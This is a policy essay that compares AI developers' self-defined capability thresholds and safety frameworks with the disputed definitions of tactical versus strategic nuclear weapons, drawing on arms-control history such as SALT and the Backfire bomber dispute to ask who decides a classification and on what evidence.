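# Who decides whether an AI model is dangerous? Developer-set capability thresholds compared with the definition of tactical nuclear weapons

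## What is being compared?

A tactical nuclear weapon is a nuclear weapon for a limited military task, such as halting an enemy's advance on a battlefield. A strategic nuclear weapon has the larger purpose of destroying an enemy's capacity and will to wage war. The label depends mostly on how the weapon's owner intends to use it, and governments have never agreed on a definition. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now classify their own products in a somewhat similar way. They write down the abilities that would make a model dangerous, test their models for those abilities, and decide whether a given model has them.

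So the owner also has the main say in how something is classified. This matters because the class determines which limits apply. Until February 5, 2026, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Those limits covered only strategic weapons. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, reports that the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all tried and failed to negotiate verifiable limits on the rest. Estimates in the same service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2022) gave Russia between 1,000 and 2,000 nonstrategic warheads and the United States about 230.

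AI companies have set many of the limits on their models themselves. OpenAI's policy, for example, forbids the company to deploy a model that reaches what it calls a High capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that OpenAI places below the threshold is not subject to that requirement. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes this commitment. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish such a policy and comply with it, but lets them define the thresholds.

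### Warheads, yields and ranges

The warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes. The delivery vehicle is whatever carries it to the target, usually a missile. Military writers often distinguish the vehicle from the platform, which is the submarine or aircraft that launches it. Range is the distance the vehicle can cover. A bomb that simply falls from an aircraft has almost no range of its own, so the distance it can reach depends on the aircraft.

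Yield is the energy an explosion releases. One kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT. The US Department of Defense's *Glossary* (2020) sorts yields into five bands: very low (under 1 kiloton), low (1 to 10), medium (over 10 and up to 50), high (over 50 and up to 500) and very high (over 500). The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield of 15 kilotons, according to the William J. Perry Project's *Glossary*, which puts it in the medium band, not far above low. The term "low-yield" compares a weapon with other nuclear weapons and gives little indication of the damage it would do to a city.

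The disarmament campaign Back From The Brink (2025) gives the usual range classes for missiles: short-range ballistic missiles travel up to 1,000 kilometers, medium-range up to 3,000, intermediate-range up to 5,500, and intercontinental missiles farther. In practice, the United States uses "strategic" for three kinds of delivery vehicle, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists as long-range land-based missiles, long-range submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers.

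Yield and range need not go together, and different vehicles can carry the same warhead. The B-2, a heavy bomber based in Missouri, can carry the B61 bomb. So can the fighter aircraft that several NATO countries fly in Europe, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2026). The B61 is part of the strategic force when the B-2 carries it, while the B61s in Europe count as nonstrategic, or tactical.

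The Congressional Research Service quotes definitions of a strategic mission and of tactical nuclear use from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. A strategic mission attacks selected targets, such as factories, sources of raw material, power systems and transport, to break down the enemy's "warmaking capacity and will to make war." Its intended effect is long-term. Tactical use means using nuclear weapons against opposing forces, or the facilities that support them, to help accomplish "a military mission of limited scope," usually within the area of fighting. Neither definition contains a figure in kilotons or kilometers. Both predate the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021), which includes neither among its entries for "strategic" and "tactical."

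### Models, thresholds and safeguards

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's controls.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks from its models. The first one dates from September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published theirs, by METR's count. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or other action. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on frontier AI safety, specifies in its *Issue Brief* that the threshold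 concerns the risk a model would pose "absent mitigation measures." A model can therefore exceed a threshold and still be on sale, provided the developer has put the right protections in place.

Help with biological weapons is the standard example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds," such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A biology graduate with little laboratory experience who wants to build such a weapon would gain little from a model that only repeats their textbooks. But if the model can work out why their earlier attempts failed and tell them what to do next, they may succeed where they would otherwise have given up.

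The difference between those two cases is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Measuring uplift requires choosing a baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. A developer that compared the same models with last year's chatbots would find less uplift, because a novice using those chatbots would already have a good deal of help.

Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or theft of a model. For the biological threshold, Anthropic's list includes classifiers (filters that screen users' prompts and the model's responses), access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters, and security against theft of the weights. The company also has people try to break through the filters, and pays outsiders who succeed.

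### Criterion, measurement and determination

Any classification with consequences has three parts. The criterion is where the line is. The measurement is where the object falls relative to that line. The determination is the formal decision about which side the object is on, and it requires someone with the authority to rule and a burden of proof, meaning a rule about who has to show what, and how convincingly. Separating the three helps because people who argue about whether a weapon is "really" tactical or a model "really" dangerous often disagree about only one of them.

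New START had fairly clear criteria, but measurement was harder. A heavy bomber could carry up to 20 bombs or cruise missiles, and the number on board could change from day to day. The two governments agreed to count every deployed bomber as one warhead, as the Congressional Research Service notes. This was plainly false as a description of the bomber, but it gave both sides the same number, which mattered more for the treaty than accuracy. Measurement can also fail while the criterion stays the same. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, saying that it would keep to the central limits but stop exchanging data. The limit was still 1,550 warheads, but the United States had lost part of its means of checking whether Russia was complying.

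The biological threshold has a vaguer criterion, since "significantly help" has no unit. Developers can also measure it in several ways. In an uplift trial, researchers give some novices access to a model and compare their performance on relevant tasks with that of novices without access. METR reports that Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, using trials of this sort, tests of whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions called LAB-Bench. These methods are quite different and may give conflicting results. The results also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out the most a model can do, so a model may score poorly because it lacks the capability or because the testers did too little to elicit it.

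The last thing to compare is how it is determined that a model meets the criterion. Suppose novices who had the model do somewhat better in an uplift trial, but there are so few participants that luck could explain the gap. The model is classed as over the threshold if the developer has to rule out danger, but under it if somebody else has to prove danger. The criterion and the data are the same either way, so the burden of proof alone determines the classification. Who makes the decision matters at least as much. For a separate threshold, on the automation of AI research, Anthropic's policy treats the line as crossed "if we determine" that certain conditions hold, where "we" is the company. But Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make a case for safety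 and whether the case is good enough. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as one of the open questions.

### Properties and purposes

Criteria differ in what people have to examine to apply them. Suppose one rule bans carrying a knife with a blade longer than eight centimeters in public. Police officers can apply it by measuring the blade, and any two of them will agree. If another rule bans carrying a knife as a weapon, they have to judge what the carrier intends to do with it. The same kitchen knife is then legal in the bag of a cook on the way to work and illegal in the bag of someone on the way to a fight, and the cook's knife can become illegal if the cook's intention changes.

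The first rule uses a measurable property. When outsiders can check that property, as they can with the length of a blade, it is an observable criterion. The second rule is the civilian equivalent of mission-based classification, which sorts things by the use their owner intends for them. It is closer to what people worry about, which is stabbings, but it requires knowing the owner's intent, which the owner may have reasons to misreport.

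Yield bands and range classes sort weapons by a measurable quantity. The compute threshold does the same for AI models, sorting them by the amount of computation used to train them. The Frontier Model Forum considers compute thresholds relatively easy to understand and measure but an imperfect proxy for danger, since a small model may have harmful abilities and a large one may have none. Range has the same weakness. The Congressional Research Service points out that bombers able to reach another country's heartland could also carry weapons for use against ships, so their range did not indicate which kind of target they were for.

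The risk threshold, at the other extreme, limits the estimated probability and severity of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and they have decades of flights and crashes to estimate from. AI developers have no comparable record, which is largely why most of them chose to set thresholds on capabilities, which track danger more closely than compute does and are easier to measure than risk.

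It is not obvious whether a capability threshold is defined by a measurable property or by intended use. Testers can try to measure what a model can do. But the biological threshold also mentions a kind of user and a kind of use, and Anthropic heads the relevant column of its policy "Capability or usage threshold." One entry in that column applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, which depends partly on how an organization has chosen to use them.

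Nuclear terminology also mixes criteria, sometimes within a single reference work. The distinction between tactical and strategic weapons is "entirely based on the mission" in the William J. Perry Project's glossary, but the key feature in its entry for strategic weapons is how a country bases and delivers them. The two tests usually give the same answer, but they may not for the W76-2, a low-yield warhead that the US Navy deploys on the Trident, a long-range submarine missile. The warhead is strategic if classified by its missile, but there is a fair case for calling it tactical based on its mission. The Congressional Research Service lists it among US regional systems, whose main stated purpose is to deter limited nuclear use and nuclear coercion of allies.

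## Who decides whether a nuclear weapon is tactical?

Specialists still classify the W76-2 warhead differently. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) describes plans for new tactical weapons and gives the W76-2 as an example of those the United States already has. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts only one type of nonstrategic weapon in the US stockpile, the B61-12 bomb, and puts the W76-2 with the strategic submarine force. The facts about the warhead are not in dispute. Its yield is about 8 kilotons, its missile can fly more than 12,000 kilometers, and the United States probably made no more than 25 of the warheads.

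The definition of a tactical nuclear weapon is disputed. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes four approaches: by the range of the delivery vehicle, the yield of the warhead, exclusion from strategic arms treaties, or a combination of these. Each works poorly for at least one weapon that a government has deployed.

### Range

Range distinguished tactical from strategic weapons fairly well during the Cold War because the United States and the Soviet Union were so far apart. Both governments called a weapon strategic if it could hit the other country from its owner's territory. A nuclear artillery shell in West Germany could not reach Moscow, so an outsider who knew a weapon's range could usually guess its mission.

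But the rule assumes that a weapon is launched from its owner's territory. Some early Soviet submarine missiles had a range of only about 500 miles (800 kilometers), which would put them in the short-range class today. They were still strategic, because the submarines patrolled close enough to the US coast for the missiles to reach strategic targets.

American missiles in Europe created the opposite problem. In the 1980s the United States stationed Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in allied countries. Washington considered them nonstrategic because of their intermediate range, but they could hit central targets in the Soviet Union. For the people defending those targets, a warhead launched from West Germany differed from one launched from North Dakota mainly in that it would arrive sooner. The United States also called its nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles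 nonstrategic, although ships near the Soviet border could have used them against many of the same targets as American strategic forces.

So range and launch point matter together, and the owner chooses the launch point. The American usage suited a country with allies close to its opponent. The Congressional Research Service suggests that nonstrategic weapons got less attention in arms control debates possibly because they did not directly threaten the continental United States. In Europe, however, the plan to deploy the new missiles set off large protests.

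Range has since become less useful for distinguishing tactical weapons from strategic ones. Both countries have retired many of their shorter-range systems, and both could use long-range missiles against battlefield targets. Some weapons that analysts class as nonstrategic also have long ranges. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) includes among them the Kalibr, a naval cruise missile with a range of 2,500 kilometers. Its range is about three times that of the Soviet submarine missiles that were classed as strategic.

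### Yield

Strategic warheads used to be large partly because missiles were inaccurate. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, so if a missile's typical miss distance is halved, a warhead with about one-eighth of the yield can do the same damage to a hardened target. As accuracy improved, much smaller warheads could be used against strategic targets, and yield stopped being a good guide to a weapon's mission.

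The B61-12 bomb has a guided tail kit, so planners can choose a lower yield for a target that once required a higher one. Its maximum yield is about 50 kilotons, six times that of the W76-2 submarine warhead. A definition based on yield alone would therefore classify the warhead as tactical before the bomb, but Kristensen and colleagues count the bomb as tactical and the warhead as strategic.

Many bombs can also be set to more than one yield. The B61-3, which the B61-12 replaced in Europe, had settings from 0.3 to 170 kilotons. The lowest fell in the Pentagon's very low band, and the highest was nearly twice the yield of the W76-1, a 90-kiloton strategic warhead on the Trident missile. Someone inspecting the bomb in its vault could have learned its maximum yield, but not which setting a commander would choose in a war.

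### Treaty status and hybrids

A definition by exclusion classifies a nuclear weapon as nonstrategic if the strategic arms treaties do not limit it. The Congressional Research Service calls this an "easy" dividing line and uses it for much of its history of the subject. Anyone can apply it by reading the treaties, without knowing what the owner intends.

Weapons classed as nonstrategic by exclusion have little in common. Russia's include torpedoes, depth charges, nuclear mines, anti-aircraft missiles and the 68 nuclear-tipped interceptors that protect Moscow from ballistic missiles. Defending the capital in a nuclear war is not a military task of limited scope, but the interceptors count as nonstrategic because the treaties on offensive arms do not cover them.

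Defining nonstrategic weapons as those that strategic arms treaties don't cover is also circular as a guide to what a future treaty should cover. No strategic arms treaty has been in force since New START expired in February 2026, so the definition, read literally, now makes every nuclear weapon nonstrategic, including the 455-kiloton warheads on Trident. Nobody seems to read it that way, and analysts still use the expired treaty's list of long-range missiles and heavy bombers.

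A hybrid definition looks at several characteristics together. This works for the new sea-launched cruise missile that the United States is developing, which has less than strategic range, will probably have a fairly low yield, and would have been outside New START. But a case where all the tests agree is one where any of them would have been enough. The W76-2 is harder:

| Definition | Relevant fact about the W76-2 | Result |
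|---|---|---|
| Range | Its missile flies more than 12,000 km | Strategic |
| Yield | About 8 kilotons | Tactical |
| Exclusion from treaties | New START covered its missile | Strategic until February 2026; no sensible answer since |
| Hybrid | Low yield, long range, formerly under treaty limits | Depends on which characteristic counts most |
| Mission | Mainly to deter limited nuclear use | Arguably tactical |

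Under the hybrid definition, someone must decide how much each characteristic counts, and there is no neutral way to do that. An adversary would find it even harder to classify a weapon. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that one or two of the 20 missiles on each US ballistic missile submarine carry the W76-2, while the rest carry warheads of 90 or 455 kilotons. A Russian officer who detected a single Trident launch would have no obvious way of knowing which warhead the missile carried.

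Even under the mission test, a single plan can include both tactical and strategic uses. Elbridge Colby, now the US under secretary of defense for policy, co-wrote a 2022 report that, according to Liang, recommended planning for limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and on China's defense industry. Under the Pentagon's old dictionary definitions, an attack on troops is tactical and an attack on factories is strategic, even if the same warhead could be used for either.

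### National labels

In practice, then, the owner's government chooses the label, and different governments have chosen very differently.

Britain retired its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998, which left it with only the Trident missile. The government still wanted an option short of an all-out strike, so it gave some Trident warheads a "sub-strategic" role. It reasoned that a limited attack might persuade an aggressor to stop. By 2007 Britain still had the same type of missile, but ministers had dropped the term, arguing that any British use of nuclear weapons would be strategic in purpose.

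In 1995 NATO's defense ministers used "sub-strategic" differently, applying it to the nuclear forces based in Europe, by which they meant American bombs for use by fighter aircraft. The alliance describes the British and French forces as strategic.

Britain plans to return to delivering nuclear weapons by aircraft, buying 12 American F-35A fighters and joining NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) describe this as a plan to acquire nonstrategic nuclear weapons. "Acquire" may be a little strong, since the bombs will presumably be American B61-12s.

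In the 1970s, France deployed a short-range nuclear missile called the Pluton. Its range was only about 120 kilometers, so if fired from France it would have landed in West Germany. The French government first called it tactical, but in the 1980s it adopted the term "pre-strategic" to reflect a different purpose. France would use the missile to give the Soviet Union a final warning that a strategic strike was next, not to win a battle. France gave up its land-based nuclear missiles in the 1990s and now regards all its nuclear weapons as strategic. Its doctrine still allows for a single nuclear warning shot, which an American planner might well call limited use.

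Pakistan calls some of its nuclear weapons tactical, but India does not accept the distinction. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometers. Pakistani officials have presented short-range, low-yield weapons like it as a way to deter or stop an invasion by Indian armored forces. Shyam Saran, then head of India's National Security Advisory Board, said in 2013 that the label on a nuclear weapon used against India was irrelevant. India's official doctrine threatens massive retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere.

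The Cold War practice of classifying nuclear weapons by range doesn't help with India and Pakistan, because they share a border. A missile with a range of 60 kilometers can stop a tank column inside Pakistan. The same missile could also reach Amritsar, an Indian city of more than a million people, if launched from near Lahore.

### Is every nuclear weapon strategic?

James Mattis, then US secretary of defense, took a position close to India's. On February 6, 2018, he told the House Armed Services Committee that he did not think tactical nuclear weapons exist. "Any nuclear weapon used any time is a strategic game changer," he said. Four days earlier, his department had published a nuclear policy review that repeatedly used the phrase "non-strategic nuclear weapons." Mattis also resisted that phrase, and spoke of a "low-yield" response.

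The Congressional Research Service thinks he was probably distinguishing tactical from strategic weapons by their effect. On this view, even a small nuclear explosion would be strategic, because it would escalate the war beyond the immediate battlefield. This seems right as a warning. If the United States used a W76-2 on a Russian tank column, Russia would decide how to respond, and it would not have to accept the American description of the attack.

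Mattis's claim that every nuclear weapon is strategic is of limited use as a definition, because "strategic" then no longer distinguishes one weapon from another, and governments still have to plan for weapons that they handle quite differently. Mattis also had a reason to avoid the word "tactical". The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review proposed a new warhead, the W76-2, and calling it tactical might have suggested that it was for fighting a nuclear war.

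The best argument for keeping the category is that countries store and control tactical weapons differently from strategic ones, such as a Trident missile on patrol. In Europe, US Air Force personnel guard the American bombs, but Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian pilots are assigned to drop some of them in a war. NATO's stated procedure requires political approval from its Nuclear Planning Group and authorization from the US president and the British prime minister. Turkey hosts an estimated 20 to 30 bombs but does not let the United States permanently base the aircraft for them there, so American planes would have to fly in to collect them in a crisis.

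Russia also keeps the two groups at different levels of readiness. Its strategic missiles are ready to launch within minutes, while analysts believe that the warheads for its nonstrategic forces are in central depots, away from the launchers. Moving them out would take time, and other countries might notice. Kristensen and colleagues note that this could change. In December 2024 President Vladimir Putin called for nonstrategic nuclear forces to stay on "constant alert," but did not make clear whether he meant the launchers or the warheads. As of early 2026 they had seen no sign that Russia normally keeps the warheads with the launchers.

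Storage also affects how easily a weapon can be stolen. A missile in a silo is much harder to steal than a small, portable weapon. During the Cold War the Soviet Union spread its nonstrategic weapons over nearly 600 bases, some of them in Eastern Europe. In 2008 four senior American statesmen, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, warned that small, portable nuclear weapons were "inviting acquisition targets for terrorist groups."

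Doctrine is a weaker basis for the distinction. Nearly all of Russia's nonstrategic delivery vehicles are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so an opponent has to guess what is on board. Russia has fired several types at Ukraine with conventional warheads, including the Kalibr and the Iskander, a ground-launched missile. Strategic weapons can create the same ambiguity. Russia has also fired at Ukraine the Kh-101, a cruise missile for its strategic bombers that has a nuclear version.

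Governments should take these differences into account, but the differences do not show that "tactical" is a good name for them. A rule could refer directly to warheads in central storage, or to bombs stationed in countries that do not own them. Outsiders can at least partly check where weapons are, for example with satellite images of bases and depots, but the images cannot show what mission a weapon is meant for.

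### Current stockpiles

The uncertainty about definitions carries over into the numbers. The latest estimates by Hans Kristensen's team at the Federation of American Scientists replace the 2022 figures of about 230 American and 1,000 to 2,000 Russian nonstrategic warheads:

| Estimated warheads | United States, February 2026 | Russia, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 3,500 | 2,606 |
| Nonstrategic | 200 | 1,794 |
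| Total military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 1,020 |

About 100 of the 200 American nonstrategic bombs are at six bases in five European countries, and the rest are in the United States. The same bomb counts as strategic on a B-2 bomber, so the total of 200 includes only the bombs set aside for fighters. The United States could change that total without building or dismantling anything.

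The Russian figure is much less certain. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said Russia had about 4,600 warheads: 2,600 for strategic forces and "up to 2,000" for theater weapons, another name for tactical ones. The US government had not disclosed its estimate of the Russian total in more than thirty years. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) still cites an earlier Federation of American Scientists estimate of 1,477 nonstrategic warheads.

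Kristensen and colleagues found that their strategic estimate matched Correll's but their total was too low, so they added the missing warheads to the nonstrategic category. Most of the increase of about 300 came from this new information, not from warheads Russia had just built. The new figure is largely what was left after subtracting strategic warheads from the total, just as the definition by exclusion counts any weapon that isn't strategic as nonstrategic. The researchers say they are not highly confident in it.

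There are few independent checks on Kristensen and Korda's estimates. *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also suggests a Russian total of around 4,400, but they wrote that chapter too. Counting launchers would not confirm the total either, because many of them may have no nuclear role.

About fifteen years ago, the US government estimated that Russia had 2,000 to 4,000 nonstrategic warheads, roughly twice its recent estimate. Strategic Command predicted in 2020 that the number would grow, but the State Department reported in March 2026 that there was still no sign of a large-scale increase. US agencies' estimates differ, and the military typically uses the higher end of the range. Kristensen and colleagues warn that public debate relies heavily on the military's figures, which tend toward the worst case.

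### What an owner gains from the label

Russia has gained a good deal from having many nuclear weapons outside the strategic category. It accepted limits on its strategic forces but rejected American efforts to limit its nonstrategic weapons, which it says offset the superior conventional forces of the United States and NATO. Many of its potential targets are also near its borders, so it can reach them without intercontinental missiles. Nonstrategic weapons make up about 40 percent of Russia's stockpile and help it keep up with the combined arsenals of the United States, Britain and France.

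Tactical weapons appeal to the United States mostly because they make its threats more credible. An enemy may doubt that a president would start an all-out nuclear exchange over a regional war. In August 2026 Colby argued for "rationally employable, limited options", saying that a strategic response might cause a catastrophe out of proportion to the dispute or might lead the president to do nothing. Correll said that more tactical launchers would make adversaries less likely to consider using nuclear weapons in a regional war. A threat is more believable if the weapon seems usable, but people who think like Mattis worry that leaders may then be more willing to use it.

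Calling a weapon tactical can also help it get funded. Liang expects Congress to be more enthusiastic about new tactical weapons than about the administration's plan to put less emphasis on strategic forces. A draft bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee already recommends new air- and ground-launched tactical weapons.

Calling a weapon strategic has different advantages. France and Britain have small arsenals and do not want an enemy to think it could fight a limited nuclear war with them and suffer only tolerable damage. By calling all their weapons strategic, they deny that there is a lower level at which such a war could stay. India refuses to recognize tactical weapons for a similar reason. Pakistan would like India to believe that Pakistan could use a Nasr on the battlefield without starting a wider nuclear war, or at least that Pakistan might think it could, but India wants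 Pakistan to expect massive retaliation.

Sometimes a country can get the label it wants by choosing which aircraft will carry a weapon. The B61-13, a new American bomb, has a maximum yield of around 360 kilotons, about seven times that of the B61-12. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the same bombers and fighters could carry both. The United States currently plans to put the B61-13 only on bombers, possibly to avoid signaling that it is sending a more powerful bomb to Europe. Kristensen and Korda therefore list it as strategic.

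## How have governments settled disputes over a weapon's class?

A government can classify its weapons as it likes until it wants another government to accept a limit on them. From 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union had to agree on which weapons their treaties would cover, so they bargained over how to classify them. They seldom agreed on the class of a disputed weapon and usually found a way to proceed without settling the question, though this sometimes took years.

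### American aircraft near the Soviet Union

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. According to FAS's *SALT 1*, the Soviet side wanted to define as strategic any American or Soviet weapon that could reach the other country's territory. The definition applied equally to both countries, but nearly everything it would have added to the count was American. The United States had nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe, in Asia and on carriers, and many of them could reach Soviet targets. The Soviet Union had hundreds of medium-range missiles, but from Soviet soil these could reach only America's allies.

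The United States called its aircraft forward-based systems and saw them as part of the defense of its allies. It wanted "strategic" to mean intercontinental, which would have excluded both the aircraft and the Soviet medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union said those missiles did not threaten the United States and were for defense against third countries.

In April 1970 Vladimir Semenov, the head of the Soviet delegation, presented a draft agreement. According to *Un convitato di pietra?* (Leonardi, 2018), a history of the dispute, the draft would have required the United States to bring the weapons home, move them out of range of the Soviet Union, or retire them. It would also have barred the United States from stationing such weapons in other countries again. Accepting it would have meant undoing military agreements with allies in Europe and Asia.

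Five weeks later Semenov said the Soviet Union would want compensation in other categories if it dropped the demand. He explained in private that he meant long-range missiles on land and in submarines. On the same day, May 26, a White House committee settled on a tacit exchange in which the United States would stop asking for limits on Soviet medium-range missiles and the Soviet Union would stop asking about the aircraft. By July the American proposals no longer limited medium-range missiles, except for a ban on turning their launch sites into silos for intercontinental missiles.

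The first SALT agreement on offensive weapons, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers at 2,348 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* notes that the exclusion of bombers and forward-based aircraft partly offset the Soviet lead. In effect, the aircraft influenced the bargain without either government having to classify them. Leonardi thinks that putting off this decision led Washington to make a series of concessions in both rounds of SALT.

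The dispute returned when the second round of talks opened in November 1972 and the Soviet Union again asked the United States to withdraw the aircraft. Two years later, at Vladivostok, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. A Reagan Library document lists the Soviet decision to drop its demands over forward-based systems among the significant concessions in that deal. But in the mid-1980s a new Soviet proposal again counted every nuclear weapon able to strike the other side's territory. *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*, a primer from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, adds that the proposal left out more than 300 Soviet Backfire bombers. The dispute lasted sixteen years and faded because Soviet priorities changed. Leonardi dates the end of serious Soviet pressure to about the end of 1985, when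 Mikhail Gorbachev's new thinking began to affect security policy.

### The Backfire bomber

In the dispute over the Soviet Backfire bomber, each government used the kind of argument it had rejected when the aircraft were American. Backfire was NATO's name for the Tu-22M, which Western observers first saw in 1970. American officials who wanted to limit it argued that it was strategic because it could reach the United States. The Soviet Union replied that it was a medium-range bomber for use around the edges of Europe and at sea.

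Whether the Backfire bomber could reach the United States depended on whether it had to fly back without refueling. Croker (1980), in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a case study by a US Air Force colonel, cites an early estimate of its maximum range at 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles (roughly 8,800 to 9,600 kilometers). Its combat radius, the distance it could fly out and still return without refueling, was a little over 2,500 nautical miles (about 4,600 kilometers). SALT II later set the threshold for intercontinental land-based missiles at 5,500 kilometers. If the same threshold had applied to bombers, the Backfire would have counted as intercontinental only if its range was measured one way.

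The Central Intelligence Agency's estimate of the Backfire's range was substantially lower than that of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. Aircraft manufacturers, military laboratories and agencies in Canada and Britain spent several years on further studies. These indicated that the Backfire could just about reach the United States without refueling if it flew one way at high altitude and landed in a neutral third country, but the range estimates still differed.

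The dispute was hard to settle partly because a bomber's range varies with its speed, altitude and load. The initial American estimates also assumed that the Backfire would not refuel in the air, although it had a probe for doing so. Washington made that assumption because its own strategic bombers relied heavily on tanker aircraft, and it did not want to discuss tankers at SALT.

Better data probably would not have settled the bomber's class, though it might have narrowed the gap between the agencies. By Croker's account, the agencies already agreed that the Backfire had at least marginal intercontinental range and that its main jobs were regional and naval. About half the aircraft went to the Soviet navy. The Pentagon's SALT staff called it "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber." The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, wanted to count it because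 of what it could do. The State Department thought that a marginal ability to cross an ocean did not make it a strategic weapon.

There were also practical reasons not to count the Backfire. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap other weapons to stay under the ceiling, and American officials expected it to demand that the forward-based aircraft count too. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, had told journalists just after Vladivostok that neither the Backfire nor the American FB-111 would count as a heavy bomber, but soon afterwards he allowed the American delegation to propose including the Backfire.

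In January 1976 Kissinger took two offers to Moscow. One exempted the 120 existing Backfire bombers and counted all later ones. The other allowed up to 275 until 1982, with no limit after that. Brezhnev rejected the first, and the second did not lead to an agreement. An options paper in the Ford Library considered signing a treaty that year and leaving the Backfire and American cruise missiles for later, which would have had obvious political benefits. Ford instead gave up on a treaty before the election.

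Brezhnev had by then given his personal word to two American administrations that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber. Under President Jimmy Carter, the United States sought promises about the aircraft instead of trying to count it. At the Vienna summit in June 1979, two days before the signing of SALT II, Brezhnev handed Carter a statement, which is included in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. In it, the Soviet Union called the Backfire a medium-range bomber and promised not to give it the ability to strike the United States, even by refueling it in flight, or to build it faster than "the present rate."

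Carter asked the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to confirm that the current rate was 30 a year, and Gromyko refused to answer. The argument went on until the next day, when Brezhnev gave the number. According to Croker, he added, "Another Soviet concession!" The limit of 30 a year would have allowed about 195 new Backfires between the summit and the treaty's planned expiry at the end of 1985, more than the 156 heavy bombers the Soviet Union declared in total.

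The statement gave the United States limits on the features that worried it most without requiring the Soviet Union to concede that the Backfire was strategic. But the two governments soon disagreed about what the promises covered. In August the White House told the Senate that any significant increase in the bomber's range or payload would be inconsistent with them. The Soviet Union replied that unilateral American interpretations did not bind it.

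The Senate never approved SALT II. Carter asked it to delay the treaty in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Each government said it would comply as long as the other did, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. They again used a side statement to deal with the Backfire in 1991, when they signed START I, which cut their strategic forces. The Soviet Union declared that it would keep no more than 300 Backfires in its air force and 200 in its navy, but it still did not accept that they were heavy bombers.

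### Counting rules

SALT II avoided similar arguments about most other weapons by tying their class to things both governments could identify. It set the line for land-based missiles at 5,500 kilometers, the shortest distance between the northeastern border of the continental United States and the northwestern border of the continental Soviet Union. For bombers, the treaty named the types that counted: the American B-52 and B-1, and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. It applied the mission test only to future types, which would count if they could do a heavy bomber's job at least as well as the named ones.

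Governments set some lines by bargaining. At Vladivostok, Ford offered to count each ballistic missile on an aircraft as a separate launcher if its range was over 700 kilometers. Brezhnev wanted the line at 600. Kissinger thought they could resolve the difference "perhaps in 5 minutes," according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, and they settled on 600.

The memorandum also records the start of a longer dispute. Ford had been talking about ballistic missiles, but Brezhnev said only "missiles" when he summed up the deal, and nobody corrected him. The two governments had agreed on a number without noticing that they had not agreed on what it counted. Within months they were arguing over whether the rule applied to cruise missiles, which the United States was developing. SALT II eventually counted each air-launched ballistic missile separately, but counted a bomber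 with long-range cruise missiles only once, however many it carried.

Other rules classified a whole type of weapon by what one example had done. If either government tested a cruise missile to more than 600 kilometers, the treaty's protocol treated every missile of that type as having that range. Similarly, any launcher of a type developed and tested for missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets counted as a launcher of such missiles, whatever was inside it. These rules must have overcounted at times, but neither side had to know what was in a particular silo to apply them.

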